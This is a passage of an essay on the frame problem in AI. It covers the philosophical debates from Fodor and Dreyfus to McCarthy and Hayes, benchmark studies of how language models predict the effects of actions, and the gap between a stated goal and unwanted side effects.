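- **Computing updates cheaply.** How can the robot keep its description of the world current without checking every stored fact each time it moves its arm?
- **Finding what is relevant.** How can the robot tell which consequences to think about? If it is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed.

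A solution to one of these problems may not help with the others. A robot could have Reiter's successor state axioms, which represent non-effects concisely, and still spend its time deducing irrelevant facts about teapots, as R1D1 did about the walls. It could also update its facts very quickly but be unable to tell which ones to use next.

### Letting sleeping dogs lie

McDermott addressed how much computation updating takes in a 1987 essay whose title called AI "innocent" of the frame problem. He observed that most programs follow what he called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They change the data that represent what has changed and leave the rest alone, much as STRIPS did with its lists. The robot with the teacup would record the cup's new location and the cupboard's new contents. Because it doesn't process the other facts, the update can take little more computation with a million of them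 than with a hundred.

Fodor replied that the robot first has to know what has changed. If there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A designer can add a rule that a cup's contents move with it, but the robot then has to consider what is in the cup, and perhaps what is tied to it or resting against it. The robot can safely assume that everything else is the same only once it has found all the changes. Fodor described this as an engineer's view of "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

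McDermott answered that people are not safe in this sense either. A novice chess player can have all the information needed to foresee a disaster and still miss it. If the standard is human performance, a robot may assume that things stay the same unless it has reason to think they changed, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

This seems to me*—*

though not to Fodor*—*an adequate answer to the question about cost, since nobody needs a guarantee in order to update quickly. It excuses only some mistakes, however. Few people would pull out the wagon with the bomb on it, and few would stop to count the turns of its wheels. The robot has to make roughly the mistakes that people make and avoid the ones they avoid, which again requires it to find what is relevant.

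### Fodor's argument from holism

Fodor thought the difficulty extended to all serious thinking, whether or not it concerned actions. He made the case in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and summarized it in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985). He began with processes that use very little of what a person knows. If a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are sure he will not touch you. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. Fodor called such processes encapsulated and a system of this kind a module. A module resembles a special-purpose computer with its own small database, so it has little irrelevant information to filter out.

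Thinking is different from problem solving. A chess player's move depends on what he believes about the game and his opponent, and on whether he wants to win. Fodor compared such thinking to scientific discovery, in which a fact from one field can unexpectedly bear on a question in another. He saw the purest case in analogy, which connects subjects that nobody had thought relevant to each other.

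With what he added in 1987 and in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), the argument amounts to this:

- P1. When a person settles what to believe, anything that he already knows may turn out to be relevant.
- P2. The outcome also depends on properties of his beliefs as a whole, such as how simple they are together.
- P3. A computation, in the classical sense, responds only to the local form of the symbols it operates on.
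- P4. Therefore, settling what to believe is not a computation of this kind.

To see how P2 and P3 conflict, suppose two people learn that the trains are on strike. The news upsets the plans of the one who was going to take the train, but not those of the one who was going to walk. The sentence "the trains are on strike" has the same form for both, so its form alone cannot determine how much it complicates their plans.

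P1 by itself does not make thinking impossibly slow, because a process can have access to everything and still be fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a search engine, which can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion in a fraction of a second. But someone has to type in those two words, and Fodor's puzzle is how a mind could discover that bananas and mandolins are relevant to its problem.

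The step from P3 to P4 is more doubtful. A program can count its beliefs one at a time. Each step concerns a single sentence, but the total is a property of the whole collection. Similarly, a program might compare the news about the trains with every plan it has stored. P3 doesn't rule out computing a global property through many local steps, so the argument must also assume that those steps would take too long. With that assumption, it describes R1D1's problem on a larger scale, but gives no reason to think that such computation is impossible in principle.

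Another reply, from the thesis *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, is that Fodor's case rests on a norm of rationality that nobody could satisfy, and that this norm commits him to a false claim about how minds work. People often hold beliefs that conflict with other things they know. P1 is plausible as a claim about what might matter to a decision, but it does not follow that anyone considers everything that might.

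Other theorists accepted that only encapsulated processes are fast enough, and inferred that the mind must consist largely of modules. Carruthers (2003), in *On Fodor's Problem*, pointed out that this view must explain how a collection of specialized modules could produce flexible and creative human thinking. If it could not, that would be a good reason to doubt the view. Analogy is hard to explain this way, because a module specialized for one subject has no access to the others.

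### Who draws the boundary?

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, had argued in the 1950s that real agents have limited time and information and settle for a choice that is good enough. On this view, which he called bounded rationality, a mind can use heuristics, or rules of thumb, that usually lead to the right information, instead of searching exhaustively for what is relevant. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who study communication, defined information as more relevant to a person the more it affects what he can conclude and the less effort it takes to process. He can stop when further effort no longer seems worthwhile.

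Fodor objected that a heuristic limits the search to part of what the agent knows, and that someone has to explain how the agent chooses that part. If the agent chooses by judging what is relevant, the heuristic presupposes what it was supposed to explain. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, likewise argues that the heuristic proposals he examined fail to address an important aspect of the problem.

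Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, turned the objection into a dilemma. A limited agent might use tricks such as ignoring any feature that its options have in common, or deciding beforehand which things are worth knowing. If the agent has to recognise when a trick is appropriate, it needs a further rule to do so, and then a rule for choosing that rule. If it applies the trick everywhere, it will consider less, but there is no reason to expect that what it leaves out will be irrelevant, just as R1 considered less than R1D1 but left out the bomb.

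The second half of the dilemma is less secure than the first. Evolution or experience might have selected rules that leave out mostly the right things in the situations an agent usually meets, without the agent ever judging what is relevant. But a defender of heuristics then has to describe those rules and show that they also work in unfamiliar situations, which takes more than pointing out that human rationality has limits.

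Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 that no single process has to draw the boundary. They used Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialist processes work in parallel and compete to place their results in a shared workspace. The winning result becomes available to all the specialists, and any of them may respond to it. In Dennett's story, the plan to pull the wagon might enter the workspace. A specialist that tracks what rests on what could then respond that the bomb is on the wagon, while one that handles the colour of walls would add nothing. The robot would not have to check its knowledge one fact at a time, and the workspace could bring together results from different subjects.

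Shanahan and Baars's proposal is a more promising answer to the charge of slowness than to the question about relevance. Each specialist must still detect when the contents of the workspace concern it, and the competition must favour the bomb over a hundred trivial responses. The proposal divides the judgement of relevance into many smaller ones, which may well be easier to make, but a designer would still have to specify how each specialist makes them.

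### A regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, thought that the search for rules of relevance was a mistake. A program can recognise two dots in a picture as eyes only if it has recognised that they are part of a face. To recognise the face, it has to pick out the hair and the outline from the shadows, and these features matter only in some broader context, such as a room where one expects to find people. But the program must recognise the room by its relevant features as well. Dreyfus concluded that "the AI worker is faced with a regress of contexts".

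Dreyfus drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to explain why people escape the regress. Heidegger held that we hear a motorcycle directly, rather than first hearing a meaningless noise and then working out what it is. In his view, people are always already in a situation that means something to them, and they deal with it mostly through skill, as a carpenter uses a hammer without consulting facts about it. Dreyfus concluded that the frame problem arises only if one starts with meaningless data and tries to add the meaning by rules. As Gryz sums up this view, a different model of human intelligence would make the problem go away.

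Wheeler accepted most of this diagnosis but thought it was not yet an answer. He argued that scientists do not give up a troubled approach unless there is a rival, and that Dreyfus had not described a machine with the skills he attributed to people. Wheeler looked for a rival among robots that continually sense their surroundings instead of relying on a detailed internal model.

His clearest example was Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket, which finds a mate by his song. The sound makes the eardrum nearer to the male vibrate more strongly, and the cricket moves towards that side. Two nerve cells connect the ears to the motor system, and their timing matches the rhythm of the right song, so a sound with a different rhythm does not make the cricket move. Because the mechanism responds only to the relevant sound, the cricket does not have to decide which of the sounds around it are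 relevant.

Wheeler also described a robot that heads for a light while avoiding obstacles. As it moves, it builds a temporary map of the directions that contain obstacles and chooses the clear direction closest to the light. It never works out an object's shape or absolute position. Wheeler concluded that a machine may use internal representations without running into the frame problem, provided that they contain only what its current activity requires. Dreyfus thought that any approach with representations would run into the problem.

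Wheeler conceded that such mechanisms explain only how an agent acts well within one context. How it switches to the right behaviour in an open-ended range of new contexts is a separate problem, and he did not see how any collection of special-purpose mechanisms could solve it. He suggested that systems whose parts continually change how the other parts work might solve it. His examples were small artificial neural networks in which simulated chemicals spread and alter how whole groups of units respond. Researchers had used these networks to control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks, but Wheeler admitted that the evidence was far from decisive. Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account of the brain, in which each new experience slightly alters the entire store of memory and so changes how later situations appear to the animal.

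The cricket example supports Wheeler's point about a single context, but evolution has already fixed which sound matters to the cricket. Wheeler observed that earlier AI programs avoided the frame problem by working in small, closed worlds where their designers could list everything relevant, and the cricket's task of responding to a song is similarly closed. A robot that had to rescue a battery one day and make tea the next would need to switch between contexts, an ability that Wheeler left largely unexplained.

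Philosophers still disagree about how much of the problem remains. Dietrich (2020) argues that AI researchers' claim to have solved it leaves the philosophical problem untouched, and compares it to Zeno's paradoxes, which he thinks survive the mathematicians' solutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Richard Samuels's 2010 paper on the "many problems" of relevance, among other works, for the view that the frame problem can arise in neural networks too. Chow distinguishes six versions of the problem. He thinks people do not solve the epistemological version at all, although the way they think spares them some of the worries philosophers have attached to it.

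## Why should we expect most things to stay the same?

A program that relies on the law of inertia saves work and reaches true conclusions only if most things usually stay the same. Hayes remarked in the early 1970s that the world is, "fortunately for robots, fairly stable". He conceded that if events usually changed everything, frame axioms would be the best method.

Each action of the household robot changes only two of its 50 fluents, so inertia saves the user from writing 960 frame axioms. If each action changed 48 fluents, the user would have to describe 960 changes, and inertia would save only 40 frame axioms. Assuming that everything changes would not help much either, because a program can keep the old value for a block's colour if it stays the same, but someone has to specify the new colour if it changes.

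The premise also affects whether the program's conclusions are true. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* states the law as "Generally, things remain as they were", which sounds like a claim about the world. One could instead treat it as a convention, as McCarthy did with "birds fly", under which whoever describes an action agrees to mention what it changes. This would explain why a listener may assume that unmentioned things stay the same. But the speaker still needs a reason to believe that they do, and a robot exploring a building alone has no speaker to rely on.

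### Fodor's refrigerator

Fodor challenged the premise in his 1987 essay describing Hamlet's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this challenge as separate from his argument from holism, although he did not clearly distinguish the two. Part of his challenge is that some actions change a great deal. Painting a chair leaves most of the room as it was, but detonating a bomb does not. This point alone does little to weaken the premise, since few actions change so much and a user can describe the ones that do.

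Fodor's more serious point concerns the phrase "most things". He defined a fridgeon as any physical particle at a time when his refrigerator is on. When he turns on his refrigerator, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon. If these count as changes, that one action changes more things than anyone could list.

Suppose a robot describes a kitchen using 50 facts, one of which is whether the refrigerator is on. Switching it on changes one fact in 50. If someone adds a fact for each of 1,000 particles, stating whether it is a fridgeon (a particle that exists while the refrigerator is on), the same event changes 1,001 facts out of 1,050, or about 95 per cent. Whether most things stay the same therefore depends on the vocabulary used to describe them. Anyone measuring how much an action changes the world, for instance to penalise an AI system for changing too much, must also choose which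 variables to count.

Fodor could produce any number of such concepts, because the logical words used to define sensible concepts can also be used to define silly ones. He called the silly ones "kooky" and concluded that the frame problem is to find a rule that excludes them. He thought such a rule would require a rigorous account of how common sense sorts the world into kinds.

### Writing the change down

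Shanahan replied in 1997 that one can represent the refrigerator's effect on fridgeons concisely. For example, a user can add one definition to the axioms about the switch:

fridgeon(x, s) ↔ particle(x) ∧ on(Fridge, s)

The definition covers every particle. "Fridgeon" needs no effect axioms or frame axioms of its own, since a program can work out which particles are fridgeons from whether the refrigerator is on. Hayes likewise derived "above" from "on".

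Lormand (1991), in *Framing the Frame Problem*, applied a similar idea to the work of updating. Fodor had argued that fridgeons defeat McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy of updating only what has changed. Lormand proposed three kinds of memory: a dictionary for definitions, a database for long-term facts, and a working memory for whatever the system is currently using. To find out whether Nancy the neutron is a fridgeon, the system looks up the definition, checks that Nancy is a particle and that the refrigerator is on, draws the conclusion in working memory, and erases it after use. If someone tells the system that Nancy is a fridgeon, it stores the two simpler facts instead. When the refrigerator goes off, the system has to update only one entry.

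Lormand's rule is therefore to admit only basic concepts to the database, with an exception for defined concepts that a system uses often enough to need readily available, such as "vegetable crisper". A system that constantly needed facts about individual fridgeons would have to update many of those facts, but he did not think any strategy should be expected to prevent that.

These replies deal with two of Fodor's complaints, that fridgeons make the axioms too long and updating too slow. They do not explain why the basic fact should be that the refrigerator is on. Provided there is at least one particle, a perverse designer could take "fridgeon" as basic and define the refrigerator as on whenever something is a fridgeon. Lormand's rule would then put every fridgeon into the database. No sensible designer would do this, since a robot can hear a refrigerator hum but cannot detect fridgeons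 directly. But that reason comes from facts about refrigerators and robots, not from the logic or the rule about basic concepts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same distinction. It describes Fodor's point as metaphysical, because the law of inertia is justified only for the right choice of objects and predicates, and a concise formula about fridgeons does not show which choice is right.

### Green and grue

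The Encyclopedia compares fridgeons to an older puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Before a chosen future moment, such as noon tomorrow, something is grue if it is green. After that moment, it is grue if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green", although the two claims predict different colours for tomorrow afternoon.

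Grue causes more trouble for inertia than fridgeons do. If a program applies Reiter's frame default to both "green" and "grue", and the only event is that the clock passes noon, the program can infer either that an emerald stays green or that it stays grue and is therefore blue. It cannot infer both, so the theory has two extensions, as with the missing book. Fridgeons produce no such conflict, because facts about them always agree with facts about the refrigerator.

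Lormand warned against treating the fridgeon and grue puzzles as one. If a single particle is a fridgeon, the refrigerator is on, so every other particle is a fridgeon too. One can safely generalise from one particle to all of them, which one cannot do with grue. He is right about this difference, but in both puzzles a rule of inference that works well for familiar predicates works badly for others that are just as easy to define.

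Hayes was unimpressed by both. Seager's *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* quotes Hayes's 1987 answer to Fodor, which admits that there is no special philosophical justification for preferring green to grue but adds that there are "plenty of pragmatic reasons". Hayes thought AI researchers were looking for a notation, while the philosophers were asking them for content. Seager objects that someone with such pragmatic reasons has already chosen the right categories and only has to transfer them to the machine. That is enough for an engineer whose robot works in one kitchen, but it does not explain how the engineer came by the categories, or how a machine could find suitable ones in a place nobody had described to it.

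### Two Martians at a meeting

McCarthy and Hayes argued in their 1969 paper that the familiar way of dividing up the world is not arbitrary. They were trying to define what it means to say that a person can do something, or caused something. They treated the world as a collection of connected automata, which are machines with a limited number of states. Each machine's next state depends on its present state and the signals it receives. What a part of the world can do depends on where one draws its boundary, so they needed a reason to prefer one set of boundaries to another.

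McCarthy and Hayes imagined two Martians watching a meeting. The first divides the room into people, as we do. The second treats all the heads as one part and all the bodies as another. The first Martian can defend his division by arguing that a person's head interacts more closely with his own body than with other heads, and that it will go on interacting with that body after the meeting, when the heads stop interacting with each other.

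McCarthy and Hayes then put the argument in mathematical terms. They take an automaton with k states and no outside input, and write its states into a grid with m rows and n columns. The row gives the state of one part, B, and the column gives the state of another part, C. Any such arrangement describes the automaton as two parts that send each other signals. At first, each part has to signal its exact state, but one can merge signals that have the same effect on the receiving part. A division is informative if only a few different signals remain.

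McCarthy and Hayes thought that counting the possibilities was "not worth working out in detail", but a small case is easy to check. Let the whole have 100 states and each part ten, with at most two different signals in each direction:

1. Each of the 100 states can lead to any of the 100, so there are 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, possible automata.
2. In a given grid, B's next state depends on which of its ten states it is in and which of two signals it receives. That makes 20 cases with ten possible outcomes each, so there are 10²⁰ possible rules for B, and as many for C.
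3. There are 511 ways to sort ten states into two signals, and both parts need such a sorting. Each grid therefore allows at most 10⁴⁰ × 511², or about 2.6 × 10⁴⁵, automata.
4. Reordering the rows or columns makes no difference, which leaves 100!/(10! × 10!), or about 7 × 10¹⁴⁴, different grids.

Multiplying the last two figures gives fewer than 2 × 10¹⁹⁰ automata that can be divided in this way, or less than one in five billion. McCarthy and Hayes inferred that if a system has one division with few signals, it is very unlikely to have a second that differs by more than the names of the states. They concluded that our division of the world into separate people and things almost certainly has a "unique, objective and usually preferred status".

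### Does this answer Fodor?

McCarthy and Hayes did not apply the argument to inertia, and they wrote 18 years before Fodor's essay, so using it against fridgeons extends their argument. The extension works rather well. Treating "fridgeon" as part of each particle's own state would require a signal from the refrigerator to every particle in the universe. The ordinary description treats being on as a state of the refrigerator, so most particles need no signal about it. The ordinary description is better by this test, which does not rely on common sense or anyone's taste in concepts.

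The counting argument has gaps, however. The world is not a randomly chosen automaton, and the rarity of divisions with few signals between the parts does not show that a system with one such division has no others. Suppose three people in a room hardly interact. Separating each person in turn from the other two gives three different divisions, all with few signals. Each division keeps every person whole, so there may still be a unique finest division of the room, but the counting argument does not prove this.

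Things can change even when few signals pass between them. In a room with 20 clocks that don't affect each other, every clock changes all the time. The Martian's test supports the claim that an action in one part of the world has little effect on other parts, but it gives no reason to expect that things left alone will stay as they are.

Goodman's "grue" is harder to deal with. "Grue" means green before noon tomorrow and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means the reverse. If emeralds stay green, they change from grue to bleen at noon, so a description in those terms needs a signal from a clock to each emerald. A description in terms of green and blue is better because it needs no such signal. But if emeralds turn blue at noon, they stay grue, and the description in terms of grue and bleen is better. Applying the test therefore requires already knowing what emeralds will do after noon. The argument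 answers Fodor for someone who knows how the world works, but it does not solve Goodman's puzzle.

### Is it the problem of induction?

The problem of induction, which goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century, is how anyone can justify conclusions about the future from knowledge of the past. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1991 that the frame problem is an instance of this problem, because it also concerns which inferences about the future are justified. Fodor had similarly called the frame problem "just the problem of nondemonstrative inference", meaning inference whose premises do not guarantee its conclusion (quoted in Sperber and Wilson, 1996, *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*).

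Fetzer (2005), in the encyclopedia article *Frame Problem*, relied on Bertrand Russell's observation that the future will not be like the past in every respect, but will trivially be like it in some. We have to find the respects that matter, and Fetzer thought that laws of nature identify them. Malleability is a permanent property of gold, so we may expect it to last, but the price of gold is not permanent. If every Ferrari in history happened to be red, "all Ferraris are red" would be true without being a law, because anyone could repaint one.

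A law of the kind Fetzer wanted must mention every condition that affects the outcome. His example was a match of a certain chemical composition, which lights when struck if it is dry and oxygen is present. A system is closed if its description includes everything relevant, and anyone who knows the laws of a closed system can predict what it will do, or at least how probable each outcome is. Fetzer concluded that the frame problem is solvable in principle for closed systems with finitely many relevant properties, but not for systems whose laws or relevant conditions are unknown. A household robot would struggle to meet this requirement because nobody can list everything that might affect a kitchen, which is the qualification problem again.

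Hayes rejected Fetzer's claim in a 1991 commentary. According to Fetzer, Hayes held that the frame problem is about finding suitable ways to express inferences, not about justifying them.

Hayes seems clearly right about the logical frame problem. Suppose a philosopher proved that induction is justified, so that everyone could be certain that moving a block does not change its colour. Anyone using the 1969 axioms would still have to write F1 and all the other frame axioms. Conversely, Reiter shortened the axioms without justifying any prediction, so solving one problem does not solve the other.

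Fetzer's claim is more plausible as an account of why anyone should trust the conclusions. A user relies on past experience of guns when writing that loading a gun makes it loaded and letting the program assume that it stays loaded during a wait. According to Fetzer, even Hayes acknowledged that solving the frame problem requires a theory of causation, and the repairs to the Yale shooting problem all needed causal knowledge of some kind. But a notation can incorporate that knowledge without explaining what justifies it.

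## Do neural networks and language models have the frame problem?

Logicians ran into the frame problem because they stored a program's knowledge as sentences and needed further sentences, called frame axioms, to say what each action leaves unchanged. A neural network instead stores its knowledge in the strengths of the connections between a large number of simple units. A training procedure adjusts these strengths until the network gives the right outputs for its examples. A language model is a neural network trained this way to continue a text. Nobody writes frame axioms for it, so the problem of shortening a long list of them does not arise.

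Whether a network thereby escapes the wider problem depends on how one states it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the problem into two questions. The first is how sentence-like representations could capture what is relevant when anything might turn out to be relevant. A system without such representations avoids this question almost by definition. The second is how a process of inference could keep to what is relevant without taking too long, and this question is not specific to sentence-like representations. A network that controls Dennett's robot still has to act on the fact that the bomb is on the wagon and ignore the colour of the walls. The Encyclopedia cites Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010) for the view that the frame problem can arise in networks too. In this limited form the view is hard to deny, since a network can predict wrongly even though nobody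 has to write axioms for it.

Researchers can test a system's ability to predict what an action leaves unchanged separately from its ability to pick out what is relevant. Dennett's robot R1D1 had the first ability but not the second.

### Asking a model what is still true

In *ACPBench*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024) tested the first ability with questions about 13 small worlds, such as a ferry that carries cars between ports. They used templates to translate the worlds into English from PDDL, the planning language with add and delete lists. In the progression task, the model reads a description of the current state and an action, and has to identify which facts hold after the action. The correct answers follow from the action's add and delete lists, so STRIPS could compute all of them.

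Kokel and colleagues asked about four groups of facts: those that stay true, become false, become true and stay false. The first and last groups test the two halves of the law of inertia. The scores below pool all four groups. They are from 2024 and now out of date.

| Model | Yes/no questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 65% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 93% | 94% |
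| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95% | 90% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 98% | 96% |

Each kind had 130 questions, so the best models differ by only a few answers. Large models could thus already predict fairly reliably what a single action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

The models did less well when they had to follow a whole plan. *ProRAC* (2025) reports GPT-4o's results on multiple-choice questions from six of these worlds. GPT-4o answered 80 to 100 per cent of the progression questions correctly in each world, but its scores ranged from 30 to 100 per cent when it had to judge whether a sequence of actions was a valid plan. Checking a plan also involves preconditions and goals, so we cannot attribute the difference to inertia alone.

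### Nineteen actions later

Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) studied longer action sequences in *ActionReasoningBench*. They asked what is true after 1, 10 or 19 actions in eight worlds from planning competitions, and distinguished facts by how they can change. Some facts never change, such as whether two locations are connected. Others change as a direct effect of an action, and others only indirectly.

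GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 stayed about as accurate on directly changed facts as the sequences grew longer, but they became less accurate on facts that never change. One would expect the opposite from a program with an inertia rule. STRIPS, for example, would keep a connection between two locations on its list because no action deletes it.

Handa and colleagues suggest that the models overlooked these facts because they do not appear in any action's effects, much as a model can miss a detail buried in a long document. If so, the models failed to bring up the connection rather than wrongly predicting that it would disappear, so the mistake looks more like a failure to find information than a failure of inertia. The models were also about 12 per cent less accurate on questions about facts that are false. One reason for caution is that another language model graded most of the answers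 that were not simply true or false.

To test indirect effects, Handa and colleagues added rules to the original worlds. In the blocks world, for example, a block is "stable" if it is clear and on the table, and it is clear if nothing is on it. Lifting A off B can therefore make B stable, although the description of lifting does not include this effect. Some of the added facts depended on others, up to four levels deep.

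When the models had to write out the facts themselves, GPT-4o got none of these questions right and o1-preview got 7 out of 38. On true/false questions, GPT-4o scored 81 per cent after one action and 57 per cent after 10 or 19, while o1-preview's score fell from 86 to 71 per cent. These percentages are rough because there were only about 20 true/false questions or fewer for each number of actions.

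GPT-4o frequently left out the added facts, even though the prompt explained them. Handa and colleagues suspect that the original worlds were in its training data and that it repeated the effects it had memorised. If so, it missed the stable block because the published descriptions did not include it, which is much the same reason that a STRIPS operator misses the cup on the box.

### Results from 2026

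Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) later rewrote their questions for *ACPBench Hard* so that the model has to produce the answer instead of choosing from a list. In an early abstract, they called progression the simplest task and reported that every model they tested scored below 60 per cent on every other task.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave these questions to 11 newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. For progression, a model has to list the facts that become true and, separately, those that become false. It does not have to mention facts that stay the same, so the task tests inertia only indirectly. A model loses the point if it lists a change that did not happen.

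The models gave the right lists 46 per cent of the time overall. They were right about 85 per cent of the time on yes/no versions and about 83 per cent on multiple-choice versions. Guessing explains part of the difference, but recognising the right outcome also seems to be much easier than producing it. Qwen3.5 27B reached 76 per cent on the lists when it wrote out its reasoning first.

Huang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict from a Qwen3.5 model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. For progression, the classifier was right in 88 per cent of cases. In 45 per cent of cases, it was right while the model's reply was wrong. So the network often contained usable information about what the action does, but that information did not determine its reply. This does not show that the model "knew" the answer in any stronger sense, because the classifier, unlike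 the model, had been given the right answers to learn from.

In another experiment, Qwen3.5 27B had to write a Python program that represents the problem and works through its possible states. Its score for progression fell from 76 to 13 per cent. On two of the other tasks, where Huang and colleagues counted the causes of failure, most failures came from errors in the model's programs, which often encoded the wrong problem. As with McCarthy's axioms, the hard part was describing the problem correctly. For the 325 of the 1,040 questions where a program enumerated the states correctly, the final answer was always right.

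Larger models and longer written reasoning improved scores on progression far more than scores on questions about which facts or actions could ever become possible. Predicting one step is thus only part of planning. Huang and colleagues tested no models with more than 27 billion parameters and no leading proprietary systems, so their scores don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

### A general default, or familiar worlds?

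High scores on progression questions do not alone show how a model answers them. It might have learned a general default that nothing changes unless the description gives a reason. Or it might have been trained on so much text about ferries and blocks that it predicts each case from similar ones, without any rule that covers them all.

In *ACPBench*, Kokel and colleagues trained Granite 8B, a small IBM model, on questions from eight of the worlds and tested it on the other five. On progression in the five new worlds, its score rose from 50 to 80 per cent for yes/no questions and from 28 to 82 per cent for multiple choice. In the worlds it had trained on, it reached 98 and 94 per cent respectively. Some of what it learned clearly carried over to the new worlds. But if it had learned a rule that applied equally everywhere, the gap between the trained and new worlds should have been smaller,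 unless the new worlds were harder to read for other reasons.

Another approach is to test models on disguised versions of familiar problems. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes 1,805 multiple-choice questions based on PlanBench, an earlier collection of planning problems. Some of the problems are obfuscated to separate reasoning from prior knowledge. If a model solves the ordinary version of a problem but fails the disguised one, it was probably relying on familiarity. Success on both would be better evidence that the model applies a general rule.

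Even that would not show that the model can cope with a real kitchen. In these test worlds, as in any PDDL description, "nothing else changes" is true by definition, and a model does well by assuming it. In a real room, a model that applied the default strictly would get the cup on the box wrong, while one that drew on ordinary experience of boxes and cups might get it right. Relying on familiar cases, which hurts a model in a disguised puzzle, can therefore help it in a kitchen. A test of common sense would need questions about invented worlds where the default is correct, and about ordinary ones where a person would know to depart from it.

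### Can a model tell what matters?

Most language models process text with a mechanism called attention. For each word it processes, the network gives the earlier words different weights and draws more heavily on those with higher weights. In a sense it examines everything, as Dennett's robot R2D1 did, but it does so in parallel and without listing the facts it ignores.

This partly answers the worry about time, but it does not explain why the weights should favour the right facts. The weights come from training, so they may work well in situations like those in the training text and badly in unusual ones. Attention also covers only the text the model has been given. If that text does not mention the bomb, the model has to infer that it should check for one.

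In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tried to measure how well models select information. The prompt casts the model as a city guide and lists ten facts, including that a café is on the street, a car has broken down, children are playing in the square, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, trains are late, and mimosa is in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, and recommend a route. It then has to revise the plan because the path near the café is closed and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum.

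Oka gave the prompt five times to each of 13 models, without examples. GPT-4o graded the answers on six criteria, including the selection of relevant information and adaptability, for a maximum of 60 points. The average scores included:

| Model | Score out of 60 |
|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 41.0 |
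| Phi-3 mini (Microsoft) | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (Meta) | 27.8 |
| Phi-1 (Microsoft) | 0.0 |

A second prompt concerned the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get their meaning. The models had to write about an invented object called a "kluben", and the leading models scored somewhat higher on this than on the city prompt. Oka concluded that some proprietary models may be becoming able to give meaningful and stable responses to both problems.

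The grading is a weak point. GPT-4o graded all the models' answers, including its own, although Oka replaced the models' names with numbers. It gave Phi-3 28 points and a compressed version of Phi-3 only 19, even though Oka described their answers as superficially identical. Because the prompt contains no map, nobody can check whether a suggested route leads to the library. Oka acknowledged that the study depended on a single automatic grader and called for human graders.

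The prompt also leaves out the hardest part of the philosophers' problem, which is picking out the relevant facts without a short list to choose from. In Dennett's story, R1 had to notice for itself that the fact about the bomb mattered, whereas the prompt puts such a fact on a list of ten and asks whether it matters. Huang and colleagues' results show how much a list can help. On questions about whether an action could ever become possible, their models were right 3 per cent of the time when they had to produce an answer and about 66 per cent when they could choose from four options.

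A fluent answer to Oka's prompt is therefore evidence that a model can sort a few given facts by relevance, which R2D1 failed to do in time, but not that the model would think of the right fact unprompted while doing something else. A good essay on the frame problem would not show this either, since a model could compose one from the many published descriptions of Dennett's robots. A more direct test would hide one decisive fact among thousands of ordinary ones, give the model a task that does not mention that fact, and record what the model does.

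## What does a stated goal leave unsaid?

A robot can predict everything an action will change and still do something nobody wanted. The frame problem concerns what an action will leave unchanged, but a person who gives a robot a goal also cares about what it ought to leave unchanged, and rarely says so. The two are easy to confuse because people say "everything else stays the same" for both. The phrase can be a prediction, which is true or false of the world, or an instruction, which expresses what somebody wants.

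### Coffee and a vase

Suppose Ann, who is in her study, asks a household robot for coffee. The robot can bring it from the kitchen through the hall, where it will knock over a vase, or through the garden, if the garden door is open. The successor state axioms are:

- V1. has(Ann, Coffee, result(a, s)) ↔ a = bring(Hall) ∨ (a = bring(Garden) ∧ open(Door, s)) ∨ has(Ann, Coffee, s)
- V2. open(Door, result(a, s)) ↔ a = open-door ∨ (open(Door, s) ∧ a ≠ close-door)
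- V3. broken(Vase, result(a, s)) ↔ a = bring(Hall) ∨ broken(Vase, s)

In S0 Ann has no coffee, the door is shut and the vase is whole. The planner has to find a situation s in which has(Ann, Coffee, s) is true. Two plans lead to one:

- Hall: result(bring(Hall), S0)
- Garden: result(bring(Garden), result(open-door, S0))

With V3 and the usual unique names axioms, the planner can prove that the vase is broken after the hall plan and whole after the garden plan. Its predictions are complete and correct. But Ann has her coffee in both situations, and the goal includes no ranking of the situations that satisfy it, so the broken vase does not count against the hall plan. A planner that prefers short plans will choose the hall plan, because the garden plan takes an extra action.

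Dennett's robot R1 made a different mistake: it pulled out the wagon without inferring that the bomb on it would come too. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a similar case, in which a robot with an incomplete model of a room pushes a box over a rug and dirties it. With a better model, the robot could foresee the dirty rug, but it would still have to find out whether anyone minds.

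### The long list again

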